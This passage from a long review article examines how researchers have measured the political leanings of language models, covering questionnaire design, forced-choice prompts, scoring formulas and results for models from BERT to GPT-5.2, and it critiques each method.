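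For models that write text, the frame ended with "Your response:" and the model wrote a free-form response. A stance detector then classified whether the response agreed with the statement. Three graduate students checked 110 responses by hand. Thirty had no clear stance, and on the other 80 the detector was right 97% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped responses on which the detector's confidence was below 0.9. That was also its average confidence on the clear responses, so the filter presumably removed many of those too.

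The models were spread across all four quadrants of the Political Compass. BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. Positions were more extreme on the social axis, where the average distance from zero was 2.97 out of a possible 10, compared with 0.87 on the economic axis. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people on social media argue more about social issues, which require less background knowledge than economics.

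The sample responses don't show a left tilt in GPT-3 either. GPT-2's response supported taxing the rich, while those from the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, Ada and Davinci, clearly opposed it. Davinci's responses also agreed that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker and that a company's only social responsibility is profit, and strongly agreed that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments that delay progress. These examples were also selected, so they deserve the same caution as Liu and colleagues' marijuana text.

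The gap between BERT and GPT is hard to interpret because the two families took different tests. BERT-type models filled in a blank, while GPT models wrote a response for the stance detector to classify. Part of the gap may arise because "I agree with this statement" is probably more common in ordinary writing than "I disagree with this statement", so a model filling in the blank might favour "agree" whatever the statement is. By a rough count, more than twenty of the 62 Political Compass statements express a traditional or authoritarian view, such as "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children", and only about ten express a socially liberal one. The economic statements are more evenly balanced. A model that agreed with everything would therefore look socially conservative and economically moderate, which is close to what the researchers found for BERT.

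Feng and colleagues checked whether their results were stable, using seven prompts and six ways of paraphrasing the statements, and found the models moderately stable. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a model that agrees with everything would also look stable. Reversing each statement ("Good parents never have to spank their children") would show whether a model agrees with both versions.

OpenAI had already trained the GPT-3 models in the study, text-ada-001 to text-davinci-002, to follow instructions, so they were not base models. A difference between BERT and these models could therefore come from the pretraining text, the instruction training or the test.

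### Further training on partisan news and Reddit

The strongest evidence in the study comes from an experiment that holds most of these things fixed. Feng and colleagues continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on one of six collections of text. Each collection was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and came from either news sites or Reddit. The news labels came from AllSides. The Reddit collections each held between 800,000 and 950,000 short posts, after a filter removed those that looked hateful. The researchers then gave each model the Political Compass test again.

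Training a model on left- or right-leaning text generally moved its scores in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, when its social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. A constant tendency to agree can't explain shifts in opposite directions, so the score does respond to political content, whether or not zero marks the political center.

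Most of the shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news changed it by 0.64. News had a larger effect than Reddit on the economic score (0.90 versus 0.61), perhaps because news outlets write more about the economy. The researchers also tried to make RoBERTa extremely partisan by training it on more text and for more passes. The model stayed near the centre on economics and never came close to either end of the social scale. They suspect the original training is hard to undo because it was so much longer.

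They also split the collections at Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2017. Training on the later text usually left a model further from the centre, which they see as a sign that the models picked up growing polarization. However, the left-leaning Reddit collection had more than twice as many posts after that date as before it (558,125 against 237,525), so some of the difference may come from more training. Unexpectedly, the later right-leaning Reddit posts left RoBERTa further to the left on economics than the earlier ones did. The researchers speculate that this was due to anti-establishment feeling among Trump's supporters.

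The shifts had some practical effect. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan RoBERTas to detect hate speech and misinformation. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9. The researchers report that models were generally stricter about misinformation from sources on the other side. On false stories from CNN, for instance, the right-leaning Reddit model scored 90.8 and the left-leaning one scored 84.9. But the pattern did not hold for NPR, which they also class as left-leaning. There, the left-leaning Reddit model scored 92.2 and the right-leaning one scored 84.4.

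### Books and the web

Feng and colleagues suggest that BERT looked more socially conservative than GPT because of differences in their training text. Early models relied heavily on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and later ones mostly on web pages. Modern web text tends to be more liberal than older books, they write, so the later models may have picked up more liberal views. They add that human feedback in GPT-3 and its successors may also have contributed.

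The explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. They cite Duncan Bell's article "What is liberalism?" for the difference between books and the web, but it is a work of political theory about the history of the concept and does not measure the politics of web pages. BookCorpus consists mainly of novels self-published online, not old books, and many of them are romance and fantasy from the years just before 2015. These novels may well contain more traditional ideas about families than the links popular on Reddit do, but that would need to be checked.

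RoBERTa is a further difficulty because it started out at 2.97 on the conservative side, even though about nine-tenths of its training text came from the web, including a public imitation of GPT-2's WebText. Feng and colleagues also found noticeable differences between sizes of the same model, such as the four versions of ALBERT, another relative of BERT. These versions learned from the same text, so something else must account for the differences.

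A proper test would train two models of the same design and size, one on books and one on web pages, and give both the same questionnaire, including a reversed form of each statement. Training a BERT-type and a GPT-type model on identical text would then show how much of the gap comes from the design and the method of scoring. A smaller test could reuse the partisan experiment, replacing left and right news with novels and web pages from the same years. If web text moved RoBERTa in a liberal direction and novels did not, that would support the explanation.

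### Questionnaires about GPT-3's values

Before ChatGPT's release and for a few months afterward, psychologists and computer scientists gave GPT-3 questionnaires designed to measure human values. Some of these let researchers compare GPT-3's answers with those of people who had described their own politics, although none is a test of political orientation.

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used a 30-question survey based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five about equally. The researchers asked each question 50 times and used the most common answers to compute a score for each concern. They then added up the differences between the model's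 five scores and a human group's averages, so a smaller total means a closer match. They tested four versions of GPT-3, as well as Google's PaLM, which had also had some training on instructions.

| Model | American liberals | American moderates | American conservatives | Closest of all nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 7.37 | 4.52 | 2.60 | American conservatives (2.60) |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.53 | 3.75 | 4.10 | Korean conservatives (3.50) |
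| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.83 | 2.98 | 2.57 | Anonymous online conservatives (1.23) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 3.87 | 2.62 | 2.90 | Korean moderates (1.82) |
| PaLM | 4.38 | 1.53 | 2.10 | Korean conservatives (0.90) |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that most of the models resemble conservatives. The American columns, which come from a large sample of college students, suggest a weaker conclusion, because three of the five models are closest to moderates there and all five are furthest from liberals.

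DaVinci2's resemblance to conservatives may partly reflect a lack of strong answers. If a model gives all five moral concerns a 3 out of 5, and liberals average 3.6, 3.7, 2.1, 2.1 and 1.3 (invented but realistic figures), the model's scores differ from theirs by a total of 4.8. If conservatives average 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 2.9, the total difference is only 0.4, so a model with no moral priorities would look conservative. DaVinci2 did not score every concern equally. It gave most weight to care and fairness and least to authority, which is nearer to the liberal order of priorities, but its scores were close enough together to resemble a conservative's.

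Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative made its answers *less* like those of real conservatives, because it then gave too little weight to fairness. In a simulated appeal for the charity Save the Children, it donated an average of $24 when told it was conservative, usually refusing to give anything, and $96 when told it was liberal. Abdulhai and colleagues note that some studies find American conservatives more generous than liberals, and they suggest that GPT-3 may have learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text. These results resemble a left tilt more than anything in the table does, but they concern how the model portrays conservatives rather than its default answers.

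A model's description of its own politics proved very unreliable. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, about 1,000 times on a similar survey. Its answers identified it as conservative in 99.6% of the runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the answer choices. Its moral foundations leaned right in both cases, as Abdulhai and colleagues found for most of their models.

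Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, found a similar reversal with the Human Values Scale. Each of its 21 items describes a person, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. The researchers first asked the model about each item separately, then repeated the test with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Scores run from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning the value matters more.

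| Value | Human average | GPT-3, items separate | GPT-3, earlier answers in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 4.37 | 5.12 | 2.74 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.51 | 2.17 |
| Universalism (equality, concern for all people) | 4.82 | 5.92 | 5.39 |
| Self-direction | 4.79 | 5.84 | 5.42 |

When the items were presented separately, GPT-3 rated nearly every description as being like itself, so it appeared both more traditional and more independent-minded than the average person. When the prompt included its earlier answers, its ratings were more selective and its profile resembled a social liberal's. Miotto and colleagues consider the second procedure more realistic, since people remember what they have just answered, but it also lets a few early answers influence the later ones. Their model was probably not the original GPT-3, because they mention a limit of 4,000 tokens per request. That limit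 fits text-davinci-002, while the original allowed about half as many.

Another early study looked for values in summaries instead of questionnaires. Researchers gave GPT-3 texts that expressed particular values and found that its summaries sometimes changed those values to fit American views. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this as an "American accent" and attributes it to training text that was mostly in English and from the United States. The study offers examples but no score to compare with the other results, and the American views in the summaries could be Republican or Democratic.

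In the test closest to ordinary politics, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3's original Davinci model short descriptions of real survey respondents and had it predict how each had voted for president. The predictions slightly understated support for Mitt Romney in 2012, Trump in 2016 and Joe Biden in 2020, so the errors did not consistently favour one party. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ends, which may account for some of that year's error. Because the descriptions included a good deal about each person's politics, the test mainly measures how well GPT-3 could represent different Americans.

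## Political questionnaires given to chat models

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, several groups of researchers had given it the Political Compass and similar tests, and nearly all placed it on the left. But chat models often respond to a political statement with arguments for both sides, and most of the researchers wrote prompts that ruled out such replies. Researchers still disagree about how much of the measured tilt comes from those prompts.

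### From prompt to score

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a fairly typical prompt. It tells the model that it is answering a standardized attitude survey for academic research, presents one statement, and lists the permitted answers as codes, from SA for "strongly agree" to SD for "strongly disagree". The model must return one code and no explanation. The Political Compass version has only four codes because that test has no neutral option. The researchers also used SapplyValues and 8Values, two online questionnaires with a neutral option, but told the models to choose it only when a statement "cannot reasonably be evaluated".

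Some chat models reply that they have no opinions, and researchers have no agreed way to score that. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which covered 24 chat models, Rozado asked each question up to ten times and picked an answer at random if the model never gave a valid one. In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023), Fujimoto and Takemoto asked each question 20 times and kept the most common valid answer, or the more extreme one if two were tied. More than 40% of the replies on whether marijuana should be legal were invalid, so the recorded answer is based on fewer than 12 valid replies. Picking answers at random moves a model's score towards what chance would produce, while choosing the more extreme answer in a tie moves it away from neutral.

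Repeating a questionnaire matters even when every reply is valid, because a chat model generates its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each questionnaire ten times per model and averaged the positions.

The last step is scoring. The Political Compass website does this automatically, but its makers have not published how much each answer counts. Sakhawat and colleagues submitted their models' answers to the site. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, instead had people and language models label each statement as left or right, and applied a version of the formula from Faulborn and colleagues. Here is that formula at work on three economic statements, with invented answers:

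| Statement | Agreement counts as | Forced answer | Answer if neutral is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich are too highly taxed | Right | Disagree | Neutral |
| The freer the market, the freer the people | Right | Disagree | Disagree |
| Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold | Left | Agree | Neutral |

Under the forced choice, the model disagrees with both right-wing statements, so $B_{\text{right}}$ is −1. It agrees with the only left-wing one, so $B_{\text{left}}$ is 1. The tilt is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, the left end of the scale. If neutral is allowed, $B_{\text{right}}$ is −0.5, $B_{\text{left}}$ is 0 and the tilt is −0.25. A model with one mild objection to free markets can therefore get the same forced score as a committed socialist. Löhr and colleagues allowed only "agree" and "disagree". All eight of their models scored as economically left and socially liberal, with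 economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92, but those scores don't distinguish a strong leaning from a slight one.

### ChatGPT and the German parties

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release. They used 130 statements: 38 from the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 federal election, 30 from its Dutch counterpart, the StemWijzer, and the 62 from the Political Compass. The 630 statements reported in their abstract include five further rounds of the German and Political Compass statements, which they ran to check whether the results held up.

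The Wahl-O-Mat codes agreement with a statement as 1, neutrality as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. A party earns one point for each statement where its position matches the respondent's, half a point if only one of them is neutral, and nothing if they are opposed. ChatGPT agreed that air traffic should be taxed more, was neutral on a wealth tax and agreed with a minimum wage of 12 euros. The Greens supported all three, so they earn 2.5 points out of 3, or 83%. The Conservatives opposed the first two and were neutral on the third, so they earn 1 point, or 33%.

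The table has the results for all 38 statements. Its last two columns are calculated from the parties' positions and describe two imaginary respondents, one who always answers "neutral" and one who always answers "agree".

| Party | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, statements negated | Always neutral | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 67.1% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Social Democrats | 64.5% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
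| Greens | 72.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| Liberals | 55.3% | 47.4% | 61.8% | 56.6% |
| Conservatives | 55.3% | 47.4% | 61.8% | 48.7% |
| Nationalists | 38.2% | 38.2% | 52.6% | 50.0% |

A 55% match with the Conservatives is below the 62% that a respondent with no views would get. The match with the Greens is about 20 points above what that respondent would get, so the left tilt on this test is real. A habit of agreeing with statements would also favour the Greens over the Nationalists, though by less. Hartmann and colleagues checked for this by inserting "not" into every statement, and the pattern remained. However, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that negating the Political Compass statements moved ChatGPT substantially towards the centre, although it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

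ChatGPT did not side with the left on everything. It opposed a general speed limit on motorways, and it supported keeping the constitutional limit on government debt and granting asylum only to the politically persecuted. Aldahoul and colleagues later found the same pattern on a larger scale, where strong positions offset one another and produced moderate averages.

The comparison with German voters is the weakest part of the study. Hartmann and colleagues divided ChatGPT's match with each party by the sum of its matches with all six, and treated the result as its probability of voting for that party. They concluded that ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. But this method gives every party a sizeable share regardless of the answers. It would also put the always-neutral respondent's support for the Socialists more than ten points above the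 electorate's, mainly because few Germans voted for that party.

ChatGPT's best match in the Netherlands was again the Greens, at 47%, and its Political Compass result was well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested later language models on 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and reported a wider gap: over 75% agreement with left-wing parties on average and around 30% with right-wing ones.

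### Default answers and partisan roles

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, wanted a measure that did not depend on where a questionnaire's centre lies. They had ChatGPT answer the Political Compass without an assigned role, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, then checked which role's answers the default answers resembled. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, dates the research to spring 2023 and gives the model version as 3.5.

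The researchers coded answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), collected 100 rounds with the questions in random order, and averaged the answers to each question. On supporting one's country whether it is right or wrong, ChatGPT averaged 1.42 by default, 1.43 as a Democrat and 2.41 as a Republican. Across all 62 statements, its default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its Democrat answers and −0.12 with its Republican answers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with its answers as a radical Republican was −0.86. The default answers also closely matched those it gave as a Lula supporter in Brazil (0.97) and as a Labour supporter in Britain (0.98). On 62 control questions with no political content, the default answers closely matched those of both American roles.

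A correlation of 0.96 means that the default and the Democrat ranked the statements in nearly the same order of agreement. It does not measure how far left either of them was. If the Democrat's answers ran from 0 to 3 and the default's only from 1.4 to 1.6, the correlation could still be perfect. (In fact the default's answers varied nearly as much as the Democrat's.)

A more serious problem is that no actual Democrats or Republicans took part; ChatGPT played both roles. Its average Republican, oddly, agreed more strongly than its average Democrat that globalisation should serve humanity before corporations (2.41 against 2.01), and held positions closer to the centre overall. When Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as a member of the military, the answers matched the Democrat better than the Republican, although American service members and veterans lean Republican. They took this as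 further evidence of a left bias. It could equally mean that ChatGPT was bad at playing the roles, in which case the resemblance of its default answers to a role is less informative about their political leaning. Abdulhai and colleagues had found that GPT-3 was also bad at playing such roles.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also criticized the wording of the prompt in a 2023 blog post, "Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?" As Röttger and colleagues reproduce it, the prompt supplied a list of statements and asked ChatGPT to write on each line the statement, its own choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's. It permitted only the four Political Compass answers and no explanation. Hardly any user would ask for an opinion that way, so "default" doesn't describe the result well. The answers also aren't independent, because ChatGPT's own answer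 was already on the line when it filled in the Democrat's. That could raise or lower the correlation between the two. Changing the order of the columns, or asking for each role in a separate conversation, would show by how much.

### A smaller tilt where neutral was allowed

In May 2023, Fujimoto and Takemoto gave a March 1 version of ChatGPT's model seven tests that Rozado had used on earlier versions, mainly one from January. On the IDRLabs political coordinates test, Rozado's result had been about 30% left and 45% liberal, while theirs was 2.8% right and 11.1% liberal. On the political spectrum quiz, the result fell from 75% left to 16.9% left. The exception was the Political Compass, which still put ChatGPT at 30% left and 48% libertarian.

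They suggest that OpenAI's updates had reduced the bias, and that the Political Compass differs because it has no neutral option. These explanations are compatible, since ChatGPT answered "neither agree nor disagree" to most statements on the IDRLabs test in English. If the updates had mainly made the model choose neutral more often, the tilt would shrink only on tests with a neutral option, which is roughly what happened. The tests also contain different statements, so the missing option may not explain the whole difference. Still, the same model was close to the centre on one questionnaire and clearly left-libertarian on another within a single study.

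### Twenty-five models out of 26

The study by Sakhawat and colleagues is the broadest of these tests so far, covering 26 models available in late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. According to its abstract, 96.3% of them fall in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, but this figure needs careful interpretation.

The 96.3% figure can't be exact, because no whole number of models out of 26 gives it; the appendix has 96.154%, which is 25 out of 26. The exception is Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, which scored −1.4 on the economic axis and 0.6 on the social one, placing it slightly inside the authoritarian left. The researchers also tested seven models separately for sensitivity to wording, and one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, fell in the libertarian right with an economic score of 3.0. Including these seven gives 31 out of 33, or 93.9%,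 although at least two models appear in both groups.

The percentage gives each model equal weight, however far it is from the centre. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at −6.5 and −7.8, counts as much as Grok 4, whose economic score was −0.4 and varied by about 0.4 from run to run. The 26 models are also not independent of each other, since OpenAI made eight of them, Meta four and Google three.

The "libertarian" part of the "left-libertarian" label is less well supported than the "left" part. The three questionnaires agree closely on the economic axis, with correlations above 0.9. But the social axis of the Political Compass has almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues axis for authority, on which 21 of the 26 models average slightly towards authority. The social axis correlates much more strongly with the SapplyValues axis for cultural progressivism. So these models give socially progressive answers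 about matters such as sex, religion and family, but there is little evidence that they oppose state power.

### When nobody forces the choice

Röttger and colleagues made the main argument against all such results. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three checked whether changing the prompt affected the results.

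Ten models were first given each of the 62 statements and the four options, with no instruction to pick one. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Zephyr never picked an option. The other version of GPT-3.5 picked an option once. The most compliant model, a small one from Mistral, gave valid answers 76% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor had got matching results when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand.

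The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and refused outright in only six. So the forced choice mostly replaces a substantive answer, often a balanced one, and the score does not show this.

The researchers next tried four ways of forcing the models to answer, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't comply. The two GPT-4 versions almost never complied, while the GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers at least 81% of the time. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. Forced-choice comparisons can therefore depend on which prompt the researcher chose, and they may leave out the models that are best at staying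 neutral.

Röttger and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They introduced the statements in ten ways, such as "State your opinion on" and "How do you perceive", while forcing the models to choose an answer in the same way each time. GPT-3.5's position on the two axes ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass's own chart for 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, it agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others. But it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten, and so did the Mistral model.

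In their last experiment, they asked the same two models to write a blog post, speak on a podcast or answer a reporter. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right, and most of the changes on social statements were from authoritarian to libertarian.

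A general increase in disagreement could produce most of this apparent ideological shift. Most of the test's social statements are traditional, so a model that disagrees with more of them looks more libertarian whatever its politics. Similarly, a model that had been agreeing with left-wing economic statements can move right only by disagreeing with them. These prompts also still told the models to take a clear stance, so the results do not show what a model writes when it is free to stay neutral.

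### What stability can and cannot answer

Sakhawat and colleagues designed part of their study as a reply. They took the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues, gave them to seven models, and split the variance of the scores into a part due to the model and a part due to the wording. The measure is

$$\eta^2_{\text{model}}=\frac{SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ adds up the squared distances of all the scores from their overall average, and $SS_{\text{model}}$ is the part that comes from differences between the models' own averages. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the model accounted for 97% of the variance and the wording for about 0.5%. On the social axis it was 95% and 0.6%. The abstract summarizes this as over 90%, which holds for every axis but one. On the SapplyValues authority axis the model accounted for only 73%.

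Grok 4.1 Fast, the only one of the seven models on the economic right, accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance between models on that axis, and a single outlier can inflate this measure. Recalculating without Grok from the published averages and spreads still puts the model's share at about 96%. These models therefore respond more steadily than GPT-3.5 did in 2024, perhaps partly because the varied sentence is one line in a long prompt that is otherwise fixed. Röttger and colleagues had expected later models to be steadier.

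These results don't measure how forcing a choice affects the scores, because all ten prompts forced one. A model might present the best arguments on each side of every statement when free to do so, but pick the left-wing option whenever it has to choose. It would get the same far-left score under all ten wordings, even though that score would misdescribe what it normally writes. The variance calculation counts any effect of forcing as part of the difference between models, because that effect is present under every wording.

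To answer the objection, researchers would have to give the same models the same statements in several formats: a forced choice, a choice that includes neutral, and free text that doesn't require a stance. If the scores barely changed, forcing a choice would not be distorting them. Röttger and colleagues came closest to this test. They used two models that are now old, and about a third of the answers changed.

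Faulborn and colleagues responded differently, by building a better questionnaire. To the 62 statements of the Political Compass they added 27 from the World Values Survey, whose developers documented and tested their questions. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase each statement and write its political opposite, then asked about all three versions in ten ways, which made 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on 11 models and collected 88,110 responses. Nine of the ten ways of asking let the model reply in free text, which a trained classifier then sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutrality or irrelevance. The researchers dropped about a third of the responses because the classifier was not confident enough.

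No model scored clearly on the right. The most left-leaning models scored about halfway to the left end of both axes, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 showed a larger left tilt on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey. Both sets of statements used the same prompts, so the difference must come from the statements themselves. The two sets also ranked the models somewhat differently, with rank correlations of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones.

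The framing of a statement matters a lot, as two of GPT-3.5's answers show. The model agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which is scored as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for, which is scored as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues call these responses opposite, but plenty of voters would agree with both statements.

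The tenth way of asking required a rating from 1 to 5. It shifted the scores far more than any rewording of the free-text prompts did, and in no consistent direction. That supports the objection to constrained answers, even though this scale, unlike the Political Compass, has a midpoint. The left tilt therefore still appears, though smaller, with a better questionnaire and mostly free answers. The exact scores from forced choices, however, are not very reliable.

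A forced score can still be useful for comparing models under identical conditions, or for predicting how a model will respond when a user demands a one-word answer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, limits its conclusions to positions on the Political Compass rather than political reasoning in general. Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether the scores also predict how models rate the slant of news articles. Their 26 models rated 1,063 articles, on average slightly further left than the reference labels did, but a model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors. With so few models, however, the test could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

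## The same test across model generations, sizes, languages and makers

Four studies have given GPT-3.5 the Political Compass test and reported four different positions. Röttger and colleagues list two of them, with the economic score first: about (−4, −4) from Motoki and colleagues and about (−3, −5) from Fujimoto and Takemoto. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports (−6.6, −6.1), and a study from October 2026 reports (−5.7, −3.9). All four positions are left-libertarian, but the economic scores differ by up to 3.6 points. Comparing GPT-3.5's score from one study with a newer model's score from another could easily show a shift that never happened. For a fair comparison, the same researchers need to give both models the same test and ideally change only one thing at a time.

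### Successive versions of OpenAI's models

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the Political Compass to three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Mistral Large and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They sent each of the 62 statements in a separate request, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and forced a choice among the test's four options. They ran the test four times in each of three languages. The table shows the average economic and social scores.

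| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

In English, the economic score moved 0.06 points to the left from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, while the social score became 2.2 points more libertarian. In French, the scores moved 6.6 points to the left and 7.2 points in the libertarian direction, mostly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The economic change that a study finds between generations can therefore depend heavily on the language of the test.

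Other comparisons found the opposite. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* ran the Political Compass 100 times on each model and found GPT-4 at (−5.4, −4.7), 1.2 points to the right of GPT-3.5 and 1.3 points less libertarian. GPT-4 chose a "strongly" option in about 3% of its answers. Strong answers generally count for more, so a model can move towards the centre by choosing them less often, without changing sides on any statement. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and concluded that the newer models appear less left-leaning.

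That is hard to reconcile with the table, because the two studies tested three of the same models. The wording of the statements may explain some of the difference. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the English statements, the economic scores of four of their five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right, much further than they had moved over three generations. The choice of questionnaire also matters. Barmettler found that 66 models agreed most with the left-wing parties on Smartvote's policy questions, but most with two centrist parties when asked to vote on actual Swiss referendums.

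The best-known report of a shift is *"Turning right"? An experimental study on the political value shift in large language models* (2025), by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu. Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025) reports that the researchers collected 3,000 responses to the Political Compass from each model, using three accounts and the default settings. All the versions were left-libertarian, but the newer ones were significantly further to the right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* adds that the shift appeared on both economic and social issues and was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

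The versions named in ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and two versions numbered 1106, date from June and November 2023. That was a year or more before Donald Trump's re-election, so the technology industry's embrace of him probably doesn't explain the shift. Liu, Panwang and Gu suggest that GPT-3.5 may have moved further because more people used it. But a dated version doesn't learn from its users while it is in service, so users could have contributed to the shift only if OpenAI trained the next version on their conversations. The researchers also say that the shifts were not directly linked to changes in the training data, which is difficult to establish because OpenAI doesn't disclose what data it used for each version.

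More recent comparisons have found small changes or none. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged between −1.10 and −1.18 on the Political Compass statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. *Changing Tunes* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral, but they drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became less definite. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how evenly models treat contrasting political prompts, regardless of which side they favour. The average score was 41% for GPT-4, 65% for GPT-5, 43% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for GPT-5.5. These studies show no steady movement in either direction, and the differences between neighbouring versions are often smaller than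 those that rewording a questionnaire can produce.

### Larger models and the German parties

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two German studies found that larger models agree more with left-wing parties. Both used the Wahl-O-Mat, where a neutral answer earns half a point with any party that takes a side.

Under this scoring, more frequent "neutral" answers can narrow the gap between a model's matches with left and right parties, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose a model takes a firm position on all 38 statements, and agrees with the Greens on 32 and with the far-right AfD on 8. If both parties also take firm positions throughout, its matches are 84% and 21%. If the model instead answers "neutral" to half of the statements, spread evenly over its agreements and disagreements with each party, the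 matches become 67% and 36%. The gap shrinks from 63 points to 32, although the model hasn't switched sides on any statement.

*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) tested five open models with the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election. In German, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 matched the Greens at 88% and the AfD at 21%, while the two 7-billion-parameter models matched no party above 75%. But the smallest Llama 2 chose "neutral" so often in English that the Wahl-O-Mat couldn't produce a result for it. Larger models may therefore appear more left-leaning partly because they take a position more often.

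The English answers of the two Llama 3 models don't have this problem, because neither model ever chose "neutral". The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, matched the progressive party Volt at 82% and the Pirates at 84%. The larger one matched them at 91% and 86%, which is still a difference, but a much smaller one.

Exler and colleagues compared seven open models using the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 federal election, and reduced each model's results to one number. They divided the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties in proportion to the model's match with each, then averaged the positions of those seats:

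$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

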